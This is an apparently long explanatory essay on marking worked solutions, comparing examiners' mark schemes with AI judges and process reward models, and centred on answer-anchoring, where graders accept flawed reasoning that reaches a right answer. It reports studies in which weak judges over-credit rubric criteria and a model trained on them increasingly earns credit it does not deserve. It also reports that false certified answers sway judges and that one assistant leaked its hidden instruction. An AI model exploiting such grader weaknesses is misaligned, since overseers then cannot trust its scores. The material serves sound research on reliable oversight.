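A method mark rewards a correct approach, such as squaring the side of a square to find its area. An accuracy mark rewards a correct value, but it usually depends on the method mark before it, so a right value from a wrong method earns neither. A follow-through mark, which examiners also call "error carried forward", rewards a correct method applied to a wrong value from an earlier step.

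*How can we emulate human marking of students' working*, an entry in a collection of research questions about computer-based mathematics assessment, cites two papers to support this approach. Lawson (2002) wrote that mathematicians generally accept that a wrong answer can still show that a student has learned something. Ashton and Youngson (2004) wrote that follow-through errors come up quite often in paper exams.

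Tom Bramley's article in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2009) reprints an example from a 2006 exam. The question asks how much energy three lamps transform in 12 hours. The mark scheme gives one mark for the calculation 0.018 × 12 × 3 and one for the result, 0.65 kilowatt hours, and notes that an error may carry forward from an earlier part. It also lists three wrong answers that apparently earn one mark. For example, a candidate who forgets that there are three lamps gets 0.22, and one who forgets to convert watts to kilowatts gets 648.

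An examiner can therefore award a method mark to a candidate who shows no working, because the examiner can infer from the number how the candidate probably reached it. The correct answer, 0.65, would normally get both marks without any working. The scheme labels the calculation mark "C1", and in the usual convention for physics papers in England, a C mark is compensatory: candidates who don't write the step down still earn the mark if their later work shows that they must have known it.

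That seems reasonable for this question, since few wrong methods lead to 0.65. It is less reasonable when a wrong method can easily produce the right number.

### One question marked three ways

Suppose a five-mark question asks candidates to solve 5x − 2(x − 3) = 24 and then find the area of a square with sides of x cm. Multiplying out gives 5x − 2x + 6 = 24, so 3x = 18, x = 6 and the area is 36 cm². Two candidates answer as follows.

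| Stage | Candidate P: one early slip | Candidate Q: two cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the bracket | 5x − 2x − 6 = 24 | 5x − 2x − 6 = 24 |
| Rearrange | 3x = 24 + 6 = 30 | 3x = 24 − 6 = 18 |
| Solve | x = 10 | x = 6 |
| Find the area | 10² = 100 | 6² = 36 |

P gets the sign of the 6 wrong and does everything else correctly, so its final answer is wrong. Q makes the same mistake and then subtracts 6 from 24 instead of adding it. The second error cancels the first, so Q reaches the right answer despite making one more error than P.

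Under a holistic scheme, the marker gives one overall mark, perhaps 5 for a complete and correct solution and 3 or 4 for a mostly sound one. P would probably get 3 or 4. Q would get 5 from a marker who missed the errors and perhaps 2 or 3 from one who noticed them.

The other two schemes give one mark for each of five things. With follow-through, a value earns its mark if it follows correctly from the candidate's own previous line. With dependent marks, a value must be the true one, and the candidate must have earned every earlier mark it depends on.

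| One mark for | Follow-through: P, Q | Dependent marks: P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out correctly | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A correct method of rearranging | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The value of x | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Squaring x | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The area | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Total | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |

Both schemes give P one more mark than Q. They deduct different amounts for a wrong sign, and the right amount is a question of fairness, but neither gives Q extra marks for reaching 36.

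Many schemes also award full marks for a correct answer without working. If the board adds the rule "an answer of 36 earns 5 marks" to the follow-through scheme, P still gets 4, but Q gets 5, and so does a candidate who writes only "36". When the answer is right, the mark no longer depends on the steps, so the false acceptance rate for answer-preserving flaws is 100%, however carefully the marker reads. This anchoring on the answer is built into the scheme, and a marker who follows the scheme is marking correctly.

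The board could make an exception for working that shows a wrong method. Q would then drop back to 3, but the candidate who wrote only "36" would keep all 5 marks. Henderson and colleagues found the same issue with Students D and E in the stone problem, where explaining a solution gave markers something to penalise. To avoid this, the question has to require working and the scheme has to withhold marks from candidates who show none.

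Step labels for training PRMs can be cruder than any of these schemes. Uesato and colleagues' labels depend only on where the first major mistake occurs and include no equivalent of a follow-through mark, so P and Q would receive the same labels.

According to *How can we emulate human marking of students' working*, a computer algebra system can do follow-through marking by recalculating a later step as though the earlier wrong value were right. But the system needs to know the earlier value, so designers often split a question into parts with separate answer boxes. The split reveals which method to use, and students may concentrate on each part without seeing how the solution fits together.

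### Agreement between markers is not freedom from anchoring

Research on mark schemes mostly measures whether markers agree. Bramley's study covers 38 exams taken in 2006, with 1,012 questions or question parts and over 114,000 pairs of marks. Each pair is an examiner's mark and the mark a team leader gave when checking the same response.

The median rate of exact agreement was about 99% on one-mark items and fell as the number of marks rose. Agreement was higher on what Bramley calls objective items, where the scheme gives the only acceptable answer, than on items where examiners look for points that deserve credit. The gap was about 3 percentage points on one-mark items and about 10 on items worth five to nine marks. Agreement was also lower when a scheme listed more acceptable points than there were marks.

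Markers thus seem to agree best when they only have to compare an answer with the scheme. A board could probably increase agreement by moving marks from the working to the answer, but this would make anchoring worse. Two markers who look only for 36 will both give Q full marks, while two who read every line may disagree about whether Q deserves the mark for squaring x. Bramley warns more generally that changing a scheme to improve agreement can easily make it less valid, meaning that the marks no longer measure what they should.

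The marks that help P most may also be the hardest to apply. Bramley cites earlier research at Cambridge Assessment that found lower marking accuracy on questions with error carried forward. This makes sense, because a marker who follows P's working has to check the later lines against 10 instead of the 6 in the scheme.

Listing wrong answers in the scheme doesn't necessarily help either. For objective items and short points-based ones, agreement was lower when the scheme specified an answer to reject. Bramley suggests that a marker matching text might see the rejected answer in the scheme and award the mark by mistake. But the study only compared existing questions, and boards may be more likely to list wrong answers for questions that are already hard to mark.

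Training can improve how people apply a scheme. In the same issue, Irenka Suto, Jackie Greatorex and Rita Nádas report on standardisation meetings, in which a principal examiner takes markers through the scheme and discusses difficult responses. For each of two subjects, GCSE mathematics and physics, six experienced examiners and six graduates with no teaching or marking experience marked 15 responses to each question before the meeting and 50 after it.

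The graduates improved most on questions that required more than simple matching or scanning. On these, their exact agreement with the principal examiner rose from 79% to 87% in mathematics and from 67% to 77% in physics. The experienced examiners hardly changed in mathematics (88% to 87%) and improved slightly in physics (76% to 79%). Practice may explain some of the improvement, since every marker attended a meeting.

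This is encouraging, because markers have to read the working on these questions. But accuracy here means agreement with the principal examiner's marks. If the principal examiner gives Q 5 marks, the other markers will learn to give it 5 too if the meeting succeeds.

Markers can also use a detailed rubric without judging each criterion separately. They may settle on a grade first and then tick boxes to match it, or read unstated reasoning into a solution and give credit for it. Checkbox grading makes it harder to match the boxes to a grade, because markers tick criteria without seeing the points attached to them.

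A rubric may also include a requirement that markers don't want to enforce. Yerushalmi and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructors were reluctant to place the burden of proof on students. They presented their own rubric to physics teaching assistants and then held a discussion of whether the burden belongs to the student or the instructor.

### Marking schemes for AI proof graders

For AI graders, the most direct evidence about rubrics and anchoring comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that explicit instructions to penalise flawed reasoning did not close the gap between right and wrong answers. Most other studies of AI graders and rubrics measure agreement with human marks.

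Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, compared the effects of giving an AI judge a marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. They collected 435 solutions by three language models to 145 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, using the marking schemes as guides, and could give credit for valid methods that a scheme didn't include. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

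One problem asks for a proof about the roots of a polynomial. Its scheme gives 1 mark for simplifying the problem and 2 for each of three later stages. It limits the total to 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed and to 3 if the solution stops after the second stage. These limits work somewhat like dependent marks. The problem has no final answer to give marks for.

The table shows the average absolute difference between the AI judge's mark and the experts' mark for four of the six judges. The figure in brackets is the average signed difference, so a positive number means the judge was too generous on average.

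| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The marking scheme helped all six judges more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 gave especially inflated marks to weak proofs, averaging 1.7 too many for those that deserved 0 to 2. A marking scheme lists the marks for each stage, so a judge can give a confident opening only the 1 or 2 marks out of 7 that it has earned.

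Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made every judge more generous, but a reference solution by itself made every judge less generous. Anchoring on any final answer in the solution is therefore not an obvious explanation for the pattern.

The marking scheme probably helped partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a different scheme, from either the same model or another one, its marks agreed less well with the experts'. A judge given the experts' scheme can divide up the marks as they did, so it can agree with them more closely without being better at finding errors.

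Ma and colleagues built their final grader, ProofGrader, by running o3 five times with both documents and taking the median mark. This reduced the average error to 0.93. They also had it choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 marks. The best available proofs averaged 4.62, and the choices of a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

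ProofGrader still made mistakes that a marking scheme should discourage. It sometimes rewarded solutions that resembled the scheme in structure or used advanced methods, even though their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in justification. DeepSeek R1 similarly called the missing subtraction in Henry's bike trip problem a minor omission.

None of this measures answer-anchoring. But some of the problems have final answers, such as a 2024 Olympiad problem that asks for all pairs of integers with a certain property. For these problems, researchers could take weak proofs that experts gave the same mark, and compare the AI's marks for those that state the right answer with its marks for those that don't. If the marking scheme reduces anchoring, the difference should be smaller when the AI has the scheme.

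### Checking one criterion at a time

A rubric can also divide grading into yes-or-no questions about whether the work meets a single criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 such questions about research reports and records of AI agents writing software. Two groups of people answered every question independently, and the researchers resolved disagreements.

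Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy on the research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the best on the coding records, at 89.4%. The human labellers averaged about 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, measured against the final labels, so the best models were roughly as reliable as people.

Peng and colleagues found that judges make two main kinds of mistake. In "partial satisfaction", a judge accepts incomplete evidence that the work meets a criterion. In "requirement expansion", a judge adds conditions that the rubric doesn't contain. For example, the mark for squaring x is for the method, so a judge that refused P this mark because x should have been 6 would be making the second mistake.

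One example from Peng and colleagues, condensed from a real case, looks a little like anchoring. A user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant rightly refused, but revealed a hidden instruction while explaining why. The criterion was only whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met, on the grounds that the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. The judge seems to have based its verdict on the correct refusal, even though the criterion was about something else. But this is a single example, and Peng and colleagues compared the judges only with human labels, without varying the outcome.

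The study also tested some common ways of improving judges, on a fifth of the cases and with six of the models:

- Stricter instructions had mixed effects. On the coding records, requiring explicit and complete evidence improved Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.
- Asking about several criteria at once usually cost accuracy on the coding records. Every model did worse with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points. This is a reason to have AI judges apply a long mark scheme one line at a time.
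- Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts helped, but mostly within the first three to five votes.

Voting averages out random mistakes but can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. Answer-anchoring probably causes mostly repeated mistakes, since the judge sees the same right answer each time.

Weaker judges can be much less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys research on errors in automatic checkers that provide rewards for training. In one study it covers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. The judge wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly withheld credit, with false positives of 19.8% on science rubrics and 10.3% on medical ones, and false negatives of 4.4% and 6.8%, respectively. In another study, by Pan and colleagues, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from about 56% to 85% on the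 harder half of a set of disputed criteria.

These errors can become more common in training. As a model trained on the weak judge's medical verdicts, the share of newly credited criteria that its answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

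Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors in applying a rubric should be separated from errors in the rubric itself, because a better judge fixes only the first kind. If the marks are supposed to be for reasoning, the rule "an answer of 36 earns 5 marks" is an error in the rubric, and a better judge would only apply it to Q more consistently. Testing the judge against human marks wouldn't reveal the error, because human markers who followed the same rule would also give Q 5 marks.

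### Checking steps with fixed rules

In some fields, a program can check the steps without a language model. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) call such checkers Verifiable Process Reward Models in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, and use them to train language models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, meaning the risk that a study's design or conduct has distorted its results. Reviewers assess this risk using guidelines with set criteria and decision paths, so a program can check whether each step follows them.

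The trained models had F1 scores up to 20% higher than state-of-the-art models and 6.5% higher than models trained only on whether the final label was right. Their step-level decisions were also much more consistent with their final labels. A grader can mistake such consistency for soundness, as Qwen3.6 seemed to when it gave credit to wrong solutions whose steps agreed with their answers. The comparison with outcome-only training suggests that the step checks are useful, but it doesn't test whether a grader judges the same steps differently when the final label changes.

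The final answer can't affect a fixed rule that compares each step only with the one before it. In algebra, the rule could be that each equation must have the same solution as the previous one. In Q's working, the original equation gives x = 6, the next line gives x = 10, and the line after that gives x = 6 again. The rule therefore marks two errors in Q and only one in P, which correctly ranks P above Q.

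The result depends on the details of the rule. If a program instead compared every line with the original equation, it would fail Q's first line and pass the rest, because x is back to 6. It would fail every equation in P's solution. The program would therefore favour Q, even though it doesn't check the area or use a language model. This rule anchors on the value that the solution is supposed to reach, while the other rule gives P the equivalent of follow-through marks.

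Rules like these need a subject with clear rules and steps that a program can read. They would be hard to write for E's unexplained equations or for judging whether a gap in an argument is too large.

### Telling graders about their own biases

Besides giving examiners a mark scheme, examination boards check their marks and tell them where they have gone wrong. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) do something similar for an AI grader in *LUCID*. They compare its verdicts on a sample of steps with human labels, describe its biases in plain text, add the description to its instructions and have it grade new steps.

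Their main test used GPT-5-mini to grade steps from PRM800K. The model was too strict, passing 83.1% of steps when the true rate was 91.3%. It received both figures as feedback, along with a note that it was especially harsh on calculations, on steps that checked earlier work and on later steps. On a separate set of 1,000 steps, the gap between the model's pass rate and the human one shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%.

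That improvement is weak evidence of better grading, because about 92% of the steps in the test were sound and a grader that passed every step would have been even more accurate. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, which was within the noise. The feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient but not noticeably better at telling good steps from bad ones. Telling it only its overall pass rate and the true pass rate worked about as well as the full description, which also suggests that the feedback changed its general strictness.

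The strictness may be related to final answers. GPT-5-mini was slightly too lenient on steps in the first fifth of a solution, but it passed only 59.9% of steps in the last fifth, compared with 92.1% for the human labellers. Murugaboopathy and colleagues think this is partly because the model confuses a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer. They also point out that later steps are longer and more complex, and that the model may grow more sceptical as a solution goes on. Comparing late steps in solutions with right and wrong answers would help separate these explanations. *LUCID* measures agreement with human labels, not answer-anchoring.

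In another study published by Cambridge Assessment, Elizabeth Sykes and colleagues had 33 human examiners mark 100 responses to a 30-mark GCSE English question in five batches. After the second batch, all the examiners received graphs showing either how far their marks were from an agreed reference mark or how far they departed from their own usual standard. Some received two more rounds of feedback.

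The average error fell from 2.43 marks in the batch before the feedback to 2.02 in the batch after it, then to 1.75, and ended at 1.88. Neither the type of feedback nor the number of rounds made a clear difference. Since every examiner received some feedback, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The average error also combines general strictness or leniency with inconsistency from script to script, so the study doesn't show whether the examiners became better at telling good answers from bad ones.

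When an examiner is consistently too harsh or too generous, a board may instead adjust the marks afterwards, which it calls scaling. Scaling adds or subtracts marks but keeps the scripts in the same order, so if an examiner has wrongly put Q above P, Q stays above P. *LUCID* has the model grade each step again, so it could correct such a mistake, but the results on balanced data suggest that it mostly shifts the overall standard, as scaling does.

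Researchers could adapt the method to anchoring by measuring the grader's bias separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. They could then tell the grader, for example, "You miss twice as many flaws when the answer is right." *LUCID*'s results suggest the grader might become stricter with every solution, so a fair test would need sound solutions as well as flawed ones.

Exam boards could run the human version of this test through their existing checks on examiners. In on-screen marking, every twentieth script has a mark that senior examiners have already agreed. If some of these scripts contained solutions like P's and Q's, the board could see which examiners ranked Q above P. The senior examiners would have to agree on the right order first, and their mark scheme could not give Q full marks just for writing 36.

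## Hiding the answer, the points and earlier marks from graders

Even with a mark scheme, graders can notice information that should not affect the mark. Blinding means withholding that information, such as the points attached to each criterion, another grader's mark or the final answer. An examination board can hide the points and earlier marks fairly easily, but the final answer is harder to hide because it is part of the solution.

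### Hiding the points

In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren tested whether markers agree more when they can't see the points. In their system, markers tick statements about a solution and a computer adds up the marks. One question asks candidates to plot two points and draw the segment between them. One box gives 1 mark for plotting the first point correctly, and another takes off half a mark for drawing a full line instead of a segment. When the points are hidden, markers see only the statements.

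Ten markers for the Flemish Exam Commission, which examines people who don't graduate through the regular school system, marked the same 30 mathematics exams. Five saw the points only on the odd-numbered questions, and the other five only on the even-numbered ones. The table shows their agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Points hidden | Points visible |
|---|---|---|
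| 2: complex numbers in polar form | 0.812 | 0.687 |
| 3: modelling with matrices | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| 4: matrices of linear equations | 0.723 | 0.873 |
| 5: equations of a plane | 0.909 | 0.760 |
| Whole exam | 0.722 | 0.698 |

The difference for the whole exam was not statistically significant. Hiding the points significantly improved agreement on questions 2, 3 and 5, and reduced it on question 4. But with ten questions, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, only the result for question 4 remains significant. Each question also had different markers under the two conditions, so some of the differences may come from the markers.

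In Moons and Vandervieren's study, markers who could see how many points a criterion carried seem to have let that affect their judgement of whether the candidate had met it. In question 5, a missing curly bracket lost the candidate a third of the marks, and markers who could see this ticked "curly bracket is missing" much less often than markers of the same scripts who couldn't. In question 3, markers who saw the points were also more willing to accept an explanation that lacked some of the required keywords.

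Question 4 had a complicated marking scheme, and seeing the points probably helped markers catch their own mistakes on it. If they noticed that they had given similar answers very different totals, they had a reason to check their marking. The markers in the study generally preferred to see the points.

A marker who can't see the points can still see the final answer. In the five-mark question from the mark schemes above, a marker who sees that Candidate Q reached 36 might still tick "multiplied out correctly", even though Q got a sign wrong. Hiding the points would remove only one reason to do this, the feeling that a candidate with the right answer deserves more than 3 out of 5.

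### Removing the first examiner's mark

Examination boards sometimes have two examiners mark the same script. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, tested whether seeing the first examiner's marks and comments affects the second examiner's marking. She used 200 scripts from a GCSE paper in Classical Greek and 200 from one in English. In each subject, two senior examiners re-marked all 200 scripts between them under each condition, once with the original marks and comments visible and once with them removed. Neither examiner saw the same script twice.

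| Senior examiners compared with the original marks | Greek: removed, visible | English: removed, visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly the same mark | 17%, 50% | 3%, 36% |
| Average difference in marks | 2.0, 0.7 | 5.6, 1.8 |
| Differed enough to need a third judgement | 2.5%, 0% | 51.5%, 11.5% |

The Greek paper was out of 60 and the English paper out of 40, so the English examiners disagreed far more. The board sent a script to the principal examiner if the two marks differed by more than a tenth of the total. Showing the first mark therefore removed most of the disagreements that would have led to another check.

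Vidal Rodeiro suggests that the senior examiners may have been unable to ignore the first mark, or that the comments may have shown them good reasons for it that they would otherwise have missed. Judging by the average marks in English, they seem to have at least adopted the first examiner's standard. The original marks averaged 22.1. The senior examiners gave the same scripts an average of 25.3 when they couldn't see those marks, but 22.7 when they could. Nobody established which standard was right, so the shift towards the original marks could have been an improvement.

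AQA's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, a 1979 study by Roger Murphy, used much the same design and also found that removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely examiners agreed. *Examiners annotations* cites Laming's suggestion that irrelevant information influences examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. That would explain why visible marks shifted the English examiners' scores by more marks than the Greek examiners' scores, since the Greek questions mostly asked for specified responses.

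Hiding the first examiner's mark from the second makes the second mark more independent, but both examiners can still make the same mistake if they see a right answer.

### A recommended mark that is plainly wrong

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list stated which of the work's five elements were correct. About half the teachers saw work with four correct elements, for which the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

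| Fair mark | Average distance from it: colleague's recommendation | AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (recommendation too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (recommendation too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 marks off. When the recommendation was too harsh, the teachers' marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the recommendation came from an AI. The extra distance was an estimated 0.30 marks, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The source made no significant difference when the recommendation was too lenient.

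Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers believing that the AI was more able than a human colleague. This is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the human colleague's ability higher in both situations.

The trial is weaker evidence about anchoring in general. All the teachers saw a recommended mark, so we can't tell how far their marks would have been from 8 or 2 without one. Some may have disliked giving a mark as low as 2, or valued the elements of the work unequally. A group that saw only the work and the checklist would have shown how much of the difference was due to the recommended 5.

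### Judging the method before seeing the result

Some fields hide the result only until the expert has judged the method. In results-blind peer review, a journal's reviewers assess a study's question and methods without seeing its findings. A journal that uses registered reports makes its main decision before the researchers collect their data. Liking the finding can't lead these reviewers to overlook faults in the method, as it may have led the reviewers of Emerson's fabricated trial to do.

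Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst first interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's profile. An analyst who saw the profile first might read an ambiguous trace as a match because the profile contains the same feature.

The same order would suit worked solutions. A marker could judge the working with the last line covered, record a mark for reasoning, and then uncover the answer. Covering the last line would help little if the solution stated its answer earlier or the marker had memorised the mark scheme, but recording the mark first would at least make later changes visible.

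### AI judges with and without the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested a version of this procedure and several other ways of handling the answer in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to every question in numbered steps, so the 237 solutions contain errors that the models made on their own.

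Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final labels were:

- 130 sound solutions with right answers
- 83 solutions with wrong answers
- 24 solutions with right answers and an error in the steps.

Eight AI judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then looked for the first false step in each solution under these conditions:

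- No reference: the judge sees the problem and the complete solution.
- Unverified reference: the judge also sees the correct answer, described as a proposal that may be wrong.
- Certified reference: the judge sees the same answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.
- Reference revealed later: the judge gives a verdict without the reference, then sees the certified answer and may change the verdict.
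- One step at a time: the judge sees the solution only up to the current step and has no reference. A single objection fails the solution.

The table shows the averages for the eight judges. The two middle columns contain approximate values calculated from other published averages. A dash marks a value that can't be calculated from them.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Wrong answer: caught | Right answer with an error: caught | First error located |
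|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 64% | 65% | 52% | 26% |
| Unverified reference | 71% | – | 49% | 29% |
| Certified reference | 80% | 95% | 44% | 38% |
| Reference revealed later | 78% | 97% | 49% | 42% |
| One step at a time | 61% | – | – | 20% |

Certification raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The judges caught many more of the solutions with wrong answers and passed more of the sound ones, but they caught no more of the flawed solutions with right answers. Their detection rate for those fell by about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. That is compatible with no change, but a gain close to the 30 points they made on wrong answers is unlikely.

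Certification also nearly eliminated the differences between judges on solutions with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than chance without a reference, caught 96% of these solutions, and Fable 5 caught 99%. A weak judge can do this by comparing the solution's answer with the reference, without following the physics.

### How far an answer check gets

A program that only compared each final answer with the reference would do better than the average judge. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and miss all 24 with right answers and an error. It would therefore catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 77.6%, and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be

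(83 ÷ 107 + 130 ÷ 130) ÷ 2 = (0.776 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888

Judges given a certified reference scored 0.796 on average, and Fable 5, the best judge without a reference, scored 0.844. So if a developer gave a judge the reference and its score rose towards 0.888, the increase would not be evidence that the judge was reading the steps.

Among solutions with right answers, where this program does no better than chance, the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.586 without a reference and 0.597 with a certified one. It rose slightly because the judges passed more sound solutions. Yeadon and colleagues describe this as a shift towards accepting solutions whose answers match the reference, which makes judges more accurate on sound solutions and less accurate on flawed ones.

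Locating errors is a harder test because checking the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong. With the certified reference, judges correctly identified the first error in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%. Some of this gain came from flagging more solutions, which gave judges more chances to name the right step, but some remained after a correction for chance. Judges also pointed to a step after the first error more often, in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 21%. They may have worked backwards from a wrong answer and stopped before they reached the first error.

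### Swapping the certified answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the judges by keeping the solutions fixed and changing only the certified answer.

Seven judges graded 82 solutions with wrong answers after being given a false reference that listed the wrong answer as correct. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. The rate fell for all seven judges. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a reference, but only 19% with the false one.

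The judges even withdrew correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had correctly identified the first wrong step. The judges passed 98 of these solutions (55%) when given the matching false reference, but only 2 when given the true one.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges 50 sound solutions, but certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the judges' flagging rate by 58 percentage points. The seven judges made 199 new objections, and in 165 of them (83%) they blamed a step in the middle of the working.

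A judge that relies on the reference can reasonably conclude that such a solution must contain an error, but it should not label a sound step as false. The required output included a step number, which may have encouraged guessing. A person who read the objection would think the judge had found a flaw by checking the physics.

Hiding the reference solution from AI judges also protects against mistakes in the reference. In one study, judges given deliberately false reference solutions marked correct physics work as wrong. Real references can contain errors too. In a later study by some of the same researchers, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and considered the supplied answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of them. They corrected those answers before running the main tests.

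### When giving way to the reference is reasonable

A reliable certificate is good evidence, so a judge that changes its verdict after seeing one is not necessarily anchoring. Without a reference, the average judge flagged about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers and about 45 of the 130 sound ones. Nearly four in five of those flags were false alarms, so being told that all these solutions had right answers would be a good reason to doubt the flags.

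This excuse is weaker for the best judge, Fable 5, which rarely objected to sound solutions. Its published rates imply roughly eight correct objections and five false alarms among solutions with right answers. Its objections were therefore more reliable than the other judges', yet the matching false certificate changed its verdicts as much as it changed most of theirs. Some of its original objections may have been only that the answer was wrong, and a judge that trusts the certificate should withdraw those. But a judge that has identified a false step should still fail the solution, since the certificate doesn't make the step true.

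Revealing the reference later, as in sequential unmasking, worked best for locating errors, but the answer still influenced the judges. After the reveal, they newly flagged 94% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had previously passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

The judges also withdrew some of their earlier objections. Judges may change a verdict just because someone asks again, so Yeadon and colleagues included a control in which the judges reconsidered without seeing the reference. Compared with this control, learning that the answer was right raised the share of objections withdrawn by 41 percentage points for sound solutions and 19 points for flawed ones. Better judges generally distinguished more between the two, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew objections at almost the same rate for sound and flawed solutions.

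A developer could therefore compare a judge's verdict after the reveal with its recorded first verdict, accept any new objections, and send any withdrawn ones to a person. Yeadon and colleagues did not test this rule, and with weak judges most withdrawn objections would be false alarms.

### Only 24 solutions

The finding that certification doesn't help with right answers depends on 24 solutions. Eight judges graded each solution, but this doesn't make up for having so few examples of the errors.

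Most of these errors also matter less than the one in Solution C. Eight were in lines of thought that the model later abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were mathematical errors that didn't affect the requested result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions.

One of those concerned whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on its bridge. The model's answer, that it goes down, was correct, but its reasoning was that the amplitude decreases, which is about the wrong quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Bad reasoning behind a right answer is the kind of flaw that matters most for oversight, but two examples are far too few to estimate how often judges miss it.

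The labels themselves may be anchored. The people and models that produced them had access to the reference answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions with right answers. The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions. If some of the 130 supposedly sound solutions contain errors, some of the judges' apparent false alarms were correct.

The experiments with swapped answers are much stronger evidence because they compare verdicts on the same solution, across 82 flawed and 50 sound solutions. They show that the certified answer strongly affects how these judges assess steps, but not how often judges given a true reference would miss a serious flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer.

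### What a hidden reference leaves in view

Hiding the reference greatly reduced the gap between how often judges caught flawed solutions with wrong answers and those with right answers. With a certified reference, the judges caught about 95% of solutions with wrong answers and 44% of flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of 51 points. Without one, they caught about 65% and 52%, a gap of about 13 points. The remaining gap isn't necessarily due to anchoring, since an error that the solution later corrects may be harder to notice or easier to forgive.

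The judges could still see the answer at the end of each solution, so they could reward agreement between the steps and the answer, as Qwen3.6 seemed to do in the CoT-Pass@k audit. No condition hid only the solution's own answer. A test of this would remove the last line, and any earlier statement of the result, before the judges grade the steps.

A strong judge may also work out the answer itself, as many judges did in Sun and colleagues' study, although the problems there were much easier than those in Humanity's Last Exam. Hiding the reference answer probably works best when the judge can't solve the problem, but such a judge may also be unable to check the steps.

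### Judging one step at a time

Showing the judge only the steps so far hides both the reference and the solution's own answer until the end. A PRM that can't read ahead works under the same restriction. Yeadon and colleagues' judges did slightly worse this way than when they saw the whole solution without a reference. Their balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of first errors they located fell from 26% to 20%.

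One reason is that false alarms accumulate, as they do for PRMs. If a judge wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, its chance of at least one false alarm in a sound solution of 15 steps is

1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.37

Requiring two objections would cut this to about 7%, but a solution with a single false step would then usually pass.

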